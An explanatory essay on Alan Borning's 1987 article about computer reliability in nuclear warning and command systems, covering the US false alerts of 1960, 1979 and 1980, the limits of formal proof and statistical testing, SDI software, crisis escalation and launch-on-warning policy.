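# Alan Borning's "Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War" (1987) and AI in nuclear command

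## The article and the false alerts it examined

In February 1987, *Communications of the ACM* published *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, an article by the computer scientist Alan Borning about the computers that warn of missile attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Borning asked whether the United States or the Soviet Union could responsibly adopt weapons and policies that assume these computers never fail, and he thought they could not. He argued that there was considerable doubt anyone could make the systems reliable enough, given the possible consequences of a failure, but he did not try to prove that a failure would occur.

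Borning was an associate professor at the University of Washington. Some of the research came from a graduate seminar, "Computer Reliability and Nuclear War", that his department held in autumn 1982. He presented parts of an early version to a congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), and the *IPPNW Report* printed them in October 1984. Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of computing specialists worried about military reliance on computers, then helped him with the longer article. He also shortened the article into a chapter of the same title for the book *Breakthrough*.

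Nearly all of Borning's evidence about false alerts comes from the United States. He could not find out whether Soviet systems had produced them too, and he thought the Soviet government was unlikely to admit it if they had.

### How a warning reached the command posts

A missile's burning engine gives off infrared radiation, which American satellites could detect seconds after launch. Computers turned the signal into usable data within minutes. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, and the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) in Greenland, Alaska and Britain could detect it within 15 minutes of launch. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast would arrive sooner.

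Senators Hart and Goldwater gave the fullest public description of this early warning system in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), after the chairman of the Armed Services Committee asked them to investigate the alerts of June 1980. Their report was also Borning's main source for those alerts. The senators stressed dual phenomenology, the military's term for using satellites, which detect heat, and radars, which detect solid objects, to check each other.

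The results went to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command, under 1,200 feet of granite in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD's computers analysed them and passed them to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) near Omaha, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the newest submarine-watching radars also sent data directly to all four posts. The other three relied on NORAD for everything else.

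When something looked odd, officers at the four posts conferred by a fixed procedure, starting with a routine Missile Display Conference. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and ordered first steps to protect the forces. Nobody had ever called a Missile Attack Conference, which would bring in the president.

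At the lowest level, Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine Missile Display Conferences in 1979, more than four a day, and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Many infrared sources in the atmosphere and on the ground resemble a missile, but officers also held routine conferences when someone repositioned a sensor, so it is a little imprecise to call the larger figures false alarms, as people sometimes do. The 78 and the 69 are closer to what "false alarm" usually means, although a worrying detection could be a real Soviet test.

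Equipment faults were much rarer. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that a computer or communications device sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year. Nobody kept records of these faults before June 1980.

Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to a Threat Assessment Conference. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit and registered it as a submarine-launched missile. On 15 March 1980 Soviet forces fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one of them produced an unusual threat prediction. Borning discussed only the other two events, which occurred in November 1979 and June 1980.

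### June 1980: the failed chip

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. These messages had the same form as a real attack message, with a zero in the field for the number of missiles detected.

A small computer, the communications multiplexer, assembled these messages after the main computers had analysed the sensor data. One of its integrated circuits, a type 74175 chip, failed, and other digits began to appear in place of the zeros. Borning wrote that the system filled the field with random digits, which is slightly inaccurate. According to Hart and Goldwater, the digit was always a 2, but the fields it appeared in and the command post that received it varied randomly, so 000 might become 002 or 200. Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Jimmy Carter the same explanation in a memorandum, the Department of Defense's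 *False Missile Alert* (1980).

A single wrong bit could turn a 0 into a 2, since the two numbers are 0000 and 0010 in binary. Standard techniques could already catch such errors. In a parity check, for instance, the sender adds a bit that records whether the number of ones is odd or even, and the receiver counts again. A check calculated before the message reached the bad chip would have exposed the change. NORAD's messages had no such protection, which Borning called "a grave oversight".

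At 1:26 a.m. Omaha time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, where officers saw nothing unusual because their screens received data by a route that bypassed the faulty machine. They had no display of what NORAD was sending to everyone else. SAC's screens cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. After that, the Pentagon's screens began to show submarine-launched missiles.

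SAC ordered its alert crews, including about 100 B-52 crews, to board their aircraft and start the engines. Land-based missile crews went on higher alert. The aircraft that would serve as the president's airborne command post taxied into position near Washington and held there. The Pacific Command's equivalent took off from Hawaii even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat, because the take-off was part of the routine for a Threat Assessment Conference.

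SAC deliberately alerted its bomber crews this early, even on data it knew to be ambiguous, because aircraft on the ground would have only minutes to escape. Starting the engines did not commit anyone to an attack.

Officers did not believe the warning because the satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. At one point the Pentagon display showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed.

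Borning wrote that the whole alert lasted three minutes and 12 seconds, but it was far longer according to the declassified record. In the Department of Defense chronology, the Pentagon's screens first showed a false attack 12 minutes after SAC's did, and the Threat Assessment Conference ended after 32 minutes. SAC stood down a minute later. Hart and Goldwater's public version gives no total, so Borning did not get his figure there. His reference list includes a *San Jose Mercury* story of 15 June 1980, "False missile alert required 3 minutes to cancel", which was probably his source. The shorter time may be how long officers took to decide the alert was false, since the senators found that every command post had judged the data false "within minutes".

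NORAD then kept the system in the same configuration, hoping the error would recur so that engineers could find it. It recurred on 6 June at 3:38 p.m. Technicians had since added a program to intercept bad messages, but it failed to stop this one. SAC crews started their engines again, and SAC ended the alert after 17 minutes. According to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written the same day, officers settled the matter without a Threat Assessment Conference. Brown's memorandum also disclosed an earlier episode, unknown to Borning, in which the same component put 2,020 missiles on SAC's display for six seconds on 28 May.

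The chip was probably the cause, but this is less certain than Borning's account suggests. Engineers from Ford Aerospace and NORAD identified it as the cause in an engineering review. However, in a July 1980 report included in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests.

The repairs went well beyond the 46-cent chip. NORAD changed the filler so it no longer looked like an attack report, added parity and cyclic redundancy checks, and gave its officers a display of outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

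Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had judged correctly when the machines were wrong. Borning agreed about the immediate danger, though he worried that Soviet forces might react to an American alert. The senators also asked, though this gets less attention, whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack that arrived while they were tracing stray data. Brown was more pessimistic in private than the public record suggested, telling Carter that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". He wanted the repairs made with as little publicity as possible.

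### November 1979: simulated data on live screens

Seven months earlier, on 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens had shown a mass missile raid. That false data looked much more convincing because it came from a simulation of such a raid.

According to Borning, someone loaded a test tape of simulated attack data into a NORAD computer that was wrongly connected to the live warning system. The alert lasted six minutes. Ten fighters took off from bases in the northern United States and Canada, and officers held a Threat Assessment Conference. Borning attributed this false alert to human operator error and the one in 1980 to hardware failure.

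The official sources available to Borning were brief. Hart and Goldwater attributed the event, in one line, to the "inadvertent introduction of simulated data". GAO's report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* used almost the same words, and its *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) blamed lax test procedures. These accounts are consistent with Borning's but don't explain how the simulated data got into the warning system.

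Brown's explanation to Carter is now public as an attachment to a White House memorandum (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). A test attack scenario had entered the automated warning display, and NORAD's staff could not at first tell it from a real attack. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that something was wrong. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected none of the 200-odd submarine missiles on NORAD's display. Brown wrote that officers took less than six minutes to determine that the alarm was false. His remedy was to forbid connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning, which fits Borning's account of a connection that should not have existed.

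Nobody established the exact fault. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported to the Air Force chief of staff that investigators could not reproduce the precise failure in the device involved, the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was "human error, computer error, or a combination of both".

For this reason, the National Security Archive calls the familiar newspaper story, in which a staff member loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. The software was legitimately on the computers as part of a test, and investigators never explained how it moved to the live display. A tape may still have been involved, since a State Department cable from the time referred to the mistaken transmission of part of a test tape. Borning's wording is better than the newspapers', but he claimed more than the investigators had found when he called the cause human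 error. The simpler story persists, for example, in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, which describes a technician mistakenly inserting a training tape.

NORAD officers told Hart that they had asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money for it. An off-site test facility opened in September 1980, after the second round of false alerts.

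The six-minute figure is also open to question. According to a later National Security Archive posting, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an attack was under way. This account is hard to reconcile with what Brown told Carter, and it makes the episode look more worrying than either Brown or Borning acknowledged.

In a well-known account, Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles and then another reporting 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when a third call cancelled the alarm. Gates linked the calls to the exercise tapes, which would date them to November 1979. But 2,200, a count made up of twos and zeros, looks more like the output of the failed chip, so the calls may date from the false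 alert at 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980.

### October 1960: the moon over Thule

Later writers repeat the third case most. Borning wrote that on 5 October 1960 the warning system at NORAD indicated "massive attack by Soviet missiles with a certainty of 99.9 percent" because the BMEWS radar at Thule, in Greenland, had picked up the rising moon.

Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history for the US Air Defense Command, records that the Thule station had begun operating only days before the false alert. Its four fixed radars, each with an antenna 400 feet wide, swept two fan-shaped beams across the sky, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7. A computer could estimate an object's path from its position and speed in the beams. The moon rose through the lower beam and, 20 minutes later, through the upper one.

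The moon is nearly a quarter of a million miles away, and these radars had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles. The confusion was possible because a pulsed radar calculates distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. By then the radar has sent more pulses, and the late echo can look like the echo of a more recent pulse from something much closer.

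Thule also lacked tracking radars, which might have helped. The original plan paired them with the scanning radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but money ran short and construction of Thule's first tracker began only that October. In 1957 the Air Force had required the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of that requirement does not mention the moon, which supports Borning's remark that nobody had thought of the moon when specifying the system.

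NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no points of impact. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues gave the same reason in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department, and added that SAC dismissed the alarm too. *Television Actuals*, Time's review of a televised re-creation, mentioned that the objects had no point of origin either. Thompson wrote in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* that a Canadian air marshal oversaw the checking, which took 15 to 20 minutes. The newspaper *Amerikai Magyar Szó* (1961) reported that the air marshal, Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York, which made a Soviet attack seem unlikely. Engineers soon changed the system to keep moon echoes out of the computer.

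The evidence for the 99.9 percent figure is much weaker. Borning cited three sources for the incident, none of them official: a *New York Times* report of December 1960, a *Reader's Digest* article by J. C. Hubbell from April 1961, and Edmund Berkeley's 1962 book *The Computer Revolution*. The number presumably came from one of these. Neither official history gives it. Ray wrote that the moon set off alarm level five, the highest at the time, and most likely someone converted that top level into a percentage for general readers. Ray's only similar figure is a 99 percent chance of detecting a real raid once the scanning and tracking radars were working together.

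So the percentage can't be treated as a documented reading from NORAD's computers. The word "massive" is also doubtful. The television re-creation showed more than a hundred objects crossing the pole, but *4-Minute Nightmare*, a press report from just over a year after the event, described a false signal of a single incoming missile.

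## Why testing and proof could not establish reliability

Engineers could fix the faults behind the false alerts, and mostly did. Borning accepted that ordinary good engineering would make the military's computers much more reliable. In a 1977 exercise of its worldwide command network, for instance, only 38 percent of attempts to use the system succeeded, and nobody needed new science to improve on that. His central argument is about the doubt that remains after such repairs. It runs roughly as follows:

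1. A failure that could help start a nuclear war is worse than any other computer failure, so these systems must meet a higher standard than any others.
2. The designers of a very complex system cannot foresee every situation it will meet. Its specification, the statement of what it should do in each situation, will therefore have gaps.
3. A mathematical proof cannot find those gaps, because it takes the specification as given.
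4. Long use under real conditions can find them. But the conditions that matter most here are severe crises and war, and nobody can responsibly create those for a test.

Hence his doubt that anyone can make the systems reliable enough to justify weapons or policies that assume they never fail.

The argument is about what people can know in advance, so it gives no estimate of how likely a failure is. Even if a warning system ran for a century without a dangerous error, nobody would have had good grounds for relying on it at the start. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to rely on such systems, which seems right given the stakes.

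### Where failures come from

Borning worried most about errors in the specification, because all later work depends on it. For example, the Gemini V spacecraft landed 100 miles from its target because a programmer had ignored the earth's motion around the sun. The moon alert of 1960 also came from an error of this kind.

Hardware failures, such as NORAD's bad chip, are more familiar. The collapse of the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, was more surprising. In October 1980 an unusual hardware malfunction caused a high-priority process to run out of control and use up resources that other processes needed, which brought down the whole network. The designers had intended the software to prevent any single malfunction from doing this, but it had a weakness that appeared only after several years of operation.

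Hardware can also be badly designed even if every part works. Borning said the 1980 false alerts could be classed as design errors too, because NORAD's designers had left out the standard error checks.

As an example of a mistake in the software itself, Borning cited five nuclear reactors that shut down in 1979 after an error was found in a program for predicting earthquake damage. One subroutine added signed numbers, so some cancelled out, when it should have added their absolute values. He wasn't sure whether to call this a programming error or a specification error, because there was probably no separate specification.

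Maintenance introduces new errors, and Borning cited an estimate that a fix has a 20 to 50 percent chance of doing so. His best example is the first space shuttle launch, which a software problem delayed at the last minute. Four main computers ran the same program, and a fifth ran a different one as a backup. A patch for an earlier timing bug had left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would not synchronize properly at start-up. Fifty trial start-ups would have missed this fault nearly half the time. The fault was possible only because the shuttle had several computers to synchronize, a redundancy that was meant to make it safer.

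Finally, operators make mistakes. At Chernobyl in 1986, they deliberately disabled safety mechanisms to run an experiment. In a milder case at NORAD, the general in charge of combat operations tried to show the writer Daniel Ford how the special telephone to the Pentagon worked, but nothing happened when he picked it up because he didn't know he needed to dial 0.

Borning thought complexity was the underlying cause of these failures, although with hindsight it is easy to name the faulty part or person in each case. His list can't show how often complex systems fail, because he chose only cases of failure. Some complex systems are extremely reliable, such as the American telephone switches that Littlewood and Strigini (1993) mention in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. These reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large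 outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this from statistics on a great many switches in daily use, and nobody can collect similar statistics on nuclear crises.

### What a proof of correctness proves

In the 1980s some computer scientists hoped that mathematical proof could make up for some of this missing experience. A program is a precise object, so in principle a person or a computer can prove that it always meets its specification. At the time, researchers had proved simple compilers correct, but Borning thought that doing the same for the programs that analysed satellite data was well beyond the state of the art.

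Borning thought the deeper problem was that a proof shows only that two formal descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) makes this point most fully. Smith wrote it for a congress of the same physicians' movement to which Borning had presented an early draft of his paper. He wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

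Smith's simplest example is a program that factors numbers. The specification says that the program must take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. The proof is correct, but the specification did not exclude 1. Even after someone excludes 1, the program might return −1 and −14 and still meet the specification.

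A person soon notices when a specification for arithmetic omits a requirement, but outside mathematics the list of unstated requirements has no obvious end. For example, a buyer might specify a refrigerator's temperature, power use, volume and cost without ruling out a cold plastic bag or a machine that flings out projectiles when the door opens.

According to Smith, this happens because programmers work from a model of the world that leaves out whatever they consider irrelevant. They write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof can connect the program to the model, but there is no mathematical theory of how well the model fits the world.

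Even if Thule's programmers had proved before the moon alert that their software always calculated distance correctly from an echo's delay, they would probably have assumed that each echo came from the latest pulse. The software would then still have placed the moon far too near.

Borning noted that formal methods can sometimes show that a specification doesn't contradict itself, or that it gives an action for every input on a list, but they can't show that the list is complete. Smith added that trying to write a proof often exposes bugs, because it forces people to spell out their assumptions. But he also pointed out that human behaviour is very hard to specify, so designers who want a provable system have a reason to keep people out of it, even though people caught the moon error.

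Verification has improved a great deal since 1987. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years. Software now checks every step of such proofs, so hidden errors in the reasoning are much less of a concern than they were then. As of 2026, AI models can write long machine-checked proofs, which should make it practical to verify much larger programs.

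This answers much of the worry about coding errors, but it doesn't solve the specification problem. The seL4 proof still depends on a specification that people wrote and on assumptions about the hardware. AI may help designers think of situations they have missed, but no proof checker can confirm that they have thought of everything. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected that better techniques would greatly reduce errors in proofs, but that the formal description might still not match reality. There is also little data on how much proofs help in practice. Looking back at their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

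### How much testing would be enough

Borning wrote that statistical testing takes prohibitively long to show that a program's errors are rare, but he didn't calculate how long. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in a time T is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives T = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ.

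A government would need about 3,000 days of crisis without a failure, or more than eight years, to be confident that its warning system will fail less than once in 1,000 days of crisis. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, so this would take about 230 crises of that length. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 days. Even a system that only just met the target would have a 1.3 percent chance of failing in each 13-day crisis.

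Days of peacetime operation don't count as evidence that the system would be reliable in a crisis, because it would receive different inputs and its operators would behave differently. Engineers also need new evidence after each software repair, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

Stricter targets would take far too long to test. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would have to run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Waiting for one failure would take an average of more than 1.1 million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

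A program usually fails less often as programmers remove its bugs, so one possible shortcut is to extrapolate from that trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. For one program, they calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The case for redundancy depends on failures being independent. Several teams can write separate versions of a program, and the computers can then vote on the answer. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than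 independence would predict. Testers would therefore have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which is as hard as testing a single program for very rare failures. Borning was also suspicious of assuming independence, because in 1975 a single cable fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had disabled a large number of redundant safety systems.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same result using Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them on the evidence. For an observer who knows nothing else about a program, a failure-free run of any length gives only even odds of another run as long. So 3,000 crisis days without failure would give a 50:50 chance of 3,000 more. Anyone who claims better odds needs other strong reasons, such as a record of success with very similar systems.

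Testers could use computers to simulate crises quickly instead of waiting for real ones. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But the test set-up could itself be wrong, including whatever decides which answers are right. Smith had already argued that a simulation tests a program only against a model, so a simulator written by the people who forgot the moon would have left it out too.

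None of this sets one limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers who thought they had proposed one, since a protection system of a few lines of code is far easier to validate than a national air traffic network. In their 1993 paper, they also suggested avoiding the need for near-perfect software. Under British guidelines for nuclear power stations, for example, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability needed. Officers did a similar job in June 1980 when they checked NORAD's warning against other evidence.

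### The Strategic Defense Initiative

Borning called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) the most extreme example so far of an untestable system. President Ronald Reagan had proposed it in March 1983 to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Sensors and weapons, some of them in orbit, would attack Soviet missiles at several stages of flight. A study team for the Defense Department estimated that the software would need 6 to 10 million lines of code. To hit missiles while their engines were still burning, the system would have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, which left almost no time for a human decision.

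The software engineer David Parnas sat on the panel that advised the SDI organisation on computing for battle management. He had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years and did not object to defence research in general. He resigned in June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

Parnas argued that programmers would have to write the software without knowing what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, and that the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. An attack might also destroy any part of the computer network. Nobody could test the system realistically beforehand or repair it during the battle. He thought military software became reliable through repairs in the field. Navy programmers travelled to ships by helicopter, for example, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam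 still had debugging notes on their walls. Nor could anyone prove the software correct, because there was no specification to prove it against.

Some computer scientists thought this too pessimistic. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a note from a file marked with the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That may well be true, but Parnas based his argument on the methods that existed and what he expected from the next 20 years of research, not on such a law.

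The panel he had left gave a more substantial answer in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). Its members judged that the necessary hardware and software could be built with technology that might exist within several years, although they called battle management the "paramount" problem. They rejected designing the weapons first and writing the software afterwards, and preferred a decentralized system whose parts would depend less on tight coordination. They expected this system to be simpler and more robust, and thought engineers could judge the full system by evaluating small parts of it. If they were right about this last advantage, it would greatly weaken the argument about testing.

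Borning doubted that having battle stations work mostly alone would make the system easier to test. Each station would still have to do everything the whole system did, so its software would remain complex and untested in battle. The stations would also affect each other. They would need to share data to track missiles and pick out decoys, and when one destroyed a warhead, the resulting noise could confuse another's sensors. Tests of a few stations might miss these effects.

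Part of this disagreement was about how well the defence had to work. The Eastport Study Group expected the first deployments only to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. A decentralized system may be good enough for that, but Reagan's stated aim required far more. A missile defence that stops half the warheads still has some value, but a warning system that triggers a launch has much less room for error, because one false alert could start a war.

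## How a false alert could lead to a launch

Borning, like most people who had reviewed the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, thought the United States had been "nowhere near to launching its missiles" during them. He concluded that an isolated computer or operator error was probably not a primary risk of nuclear war. He worried more about an error during an international crisis, when both sides had already put their forces on alert.

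### Tightly coupled forces

In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, leaving little time to intervene. In June 1980 a single failed chip led bomber crews to start their engines and a command aircraft to take off from Hawaii. If Soviet commanders had detected this activity, they might have raised their own alert level, and the Americans might have responded in turn. Borning therefore treated the two countries' forces as one interacting system.

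Pentagon officials saw no rise in Soviet readiness that June. But Assistant Secretary of Defense Thomas Ross replied "I'm going to duck that question" when reporters asked about the danger of escalating alerts.

Borning took much of this argument from the political scientist Paul Bracken, whose *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* describes how two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast in April 1978. SAC raised the alert level at several bomber bases and moved aircraft elsewhere. Soviet forces apparently noticed, and the submarines soon went back to their usual positions. The coupling helped here because each side could see that the other had made only a limited move. Bracken feared that in a crisis there would be many such moves at once, and that each side would mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. He thought the mobilisation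 of Europe's armies had led to war in this way in 1914.

His other main example, which Borning repeated, is from the night of 5 November 1956. British and French forces were attacking Suez, there was an uprising in Hungary, and Moscow had just sent London and Paris a strong warning. American commanders then received four alarming reports, all of them mistaken or misleading:

| Report | What had happened |
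|---|---|
| Unidentified jets over Turkey | Radar had picked up a flock of swans |
| 100 Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria | A much smaller escort was bringing Syria's president home from Moscow |
| A British Canberra bomber shot down over Syria | The bomber had mechanical trouble |
| A Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles | The fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise |

The reports seemed to support each other. For example, only the MiGs could have shot down a high-flying Canberra, so the bomber's loss made the report of MiGs more believable. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the events might trigger NATO's operations plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

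The episode shows how people in a crisis can see a pattern in unrelated events. Bracken thought better sensors could make this more likely, because they would pick up more events that happened to coincide. How dangerous the episode was is hard to judge, since the White House's reaction is not fully known. It is also a weak example of tight coupling, because there is no evidence that American and Soviet forces reacted to each other that night.

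Such coincidences aren't especially far-fetched. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, the Soviet Union test-launched 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s. At that rate, the chance of a test launch in any given half-hour was about 1 in 300.

### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology makes a false alert much less likely to be mistaken for an attack if the two kinds of sensor fail independently. Suppose the satellites produce false alerts at a rate r1, each lasting a time t1, and the radars produce them at a rate r2, each lasting t2. The satellites are then on false alert for a fraction r1·t1 of the time, so false radar alerts begin during a false satellite alert at a rate of r1·r2·t1. Similarly, false satellite alerts begin during a false radar alert at a rate of r1·r2·t2. False alerts from the two systems therefore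 overlap at a total rate of about r1·r2·(t1 + t2).

If each system had one six-minute false alert a year, for example, alerts from the two systems would overlap about once in 44,000 years.

But if even one in a hundred of these alerts had a cause that affected both the satellite and radar systems, a double alert would occur about once a century. The chip that failed in June 1980 was in a machine that handled data after NORAD had analysed it, so a fault there could have produced false satellite and radar warnings at the same time.

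A crisis can weaken the check even if the sensors remain independent. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of launch-on-warning. According to Blair, NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about how likely an attack was, and positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, the intelligence might already point to an attack, so a false alert from one sensor would be enough. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a crisis as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it.

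At the illustrative rates above, the chance of at least one false alert from either sensor during a 30-day crisis is about 15 percent. The chance of overlapping false alerts from both is only about 1 in 500,000.

### Published estimates of the risk

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, used NORAD's false-alarm data to estimate the danger under a launch-on-warning policy. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 percent of the time during a lengthy crisis.

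In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a mistaken warning. Their mean estimate was 2 percent and their median was 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would believe a false warning only during a crisis, the mean fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

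These figures are closer than they look, because Wallace and colleagues assumed that a crisis was already under way. Barrett and colleagues put the average chance of a US-Russian crisis at about 2.7 percent a year, and the average chance that a leader in a crisis would launch on a convincing false warning at one half. Multiplying these by the 50 percent from Wallace and colleagues gives about 0.7 percent a year. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because Barrett and colleagues reused parts of the earlier model and relied on American alert rates from 1977 to 1983.

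The least certain number is the probability that a leader would decide to launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of no leader who had faced a convincing false warning during a crisis, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For calmer times they used a single case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gave an average probability of one third. These figures mostly reflect a lack of knowledge. Going 37 years without a nuclear war caused by a false alert doesn't narrow the estimates much either, because it rules out only yearly probabilities above about 8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Barrett and colleagues advised readers to give less weight to specific figures than to ranges and trends.

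Their analysis is more useful for showing how much decision time matters. If officers take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and resolution times follow an exponential distribution, a fraction e^(−w/y) of alarms will remain unresolved after w minutes. The model's most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. Its most likely decision time for the United States in a crisis is about 20 minutes for intercontinental missiles, which leaves only 0.3 percent of alarms unresolved. For missiles from a nearby submarine, the most likely decision time is 3.25 minutes, which leaves about 40 percent unresolved. Barrett and colleagues estimated that the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

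### Launch-on-warning and Garwin's proposal

The main reason for wanting to launch before a warhead had exploded, despite these dangers, was that missiles had become more accurate. Half of the warheads from the older American Titan II would land within about 1,300 metres of their target, compared with 280 metres for one version of the Minuteman III. Soviet missiles had improved by a similar amount. Even a heavily protected silo was now vulnerable, but with launch-on-warning the attacker's warheads would hit empty silos.

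Submarines at sea did not have this problem. But American doctrine required land-based missiles, bombers and submarines each to be able to retaliate, and the Soviet Union kept a larger share of its weapons on land. General Ellis of SAC also defended launch-on-warning as a deterrent, telling Congress that it was a useful option because an enemy could never be certain that the United States would not use it.

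Borning thought that a country with this policy would almost certainly activate it only in a crisis. Reserving it for crises would amount to admitting that the warning system was not completely reliable, yet the country would then depend on that system when caution mattered most.

The most detailed proposal for launch on warning in Borning's paper came from the physicist Richard Garwin, a well-known defence consultant. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Garwin thought the policy would strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. Garwin wanted a reliable system that the government would activate if American submarines became vulnerable. If several infrared satellites detected a massive attack, about 50 Minuteman missiles would launch without waiting for radar confirmation or an explosion. National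 leaders would only judge whether a massive attack was under way, because the response would already be decided. The missiles could fly unarmed until they received an encrypted command to arm.

Garwin also calculated the risk of an accidental launch. He multiplied the number of stray signals a missile might receive each year by the chance that one would match the launch code. Each extra digit in the code cuts that chance by a factor of ten, so a long code makes it extremely small. He found that even with 1,000 stray signals a minute, such launches would shorten the average human life by less than 0.1 seconds.

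Borning accepted the arithmetic "in a narrow sense" but called it very misleading, because it left out many other possible failures. Even a perfect code would not stop leaders from sending a valid order after a false warning, or rule out faults inside the missile. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* describes one such fault from January 1984, when a guidance computer glitch produced a message that a Minuteman missile was starting its launch sequence by itself. Security forces rushed to park a truck on the silo lid, although the officer in charge later denied there had been a real risk of launch.

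Borning's second objection was that Garwin would abandon dual phenomenology. Using several satellites protects against the failure of one, but not against a fault they all share, such as an error in the software that processes their signals.

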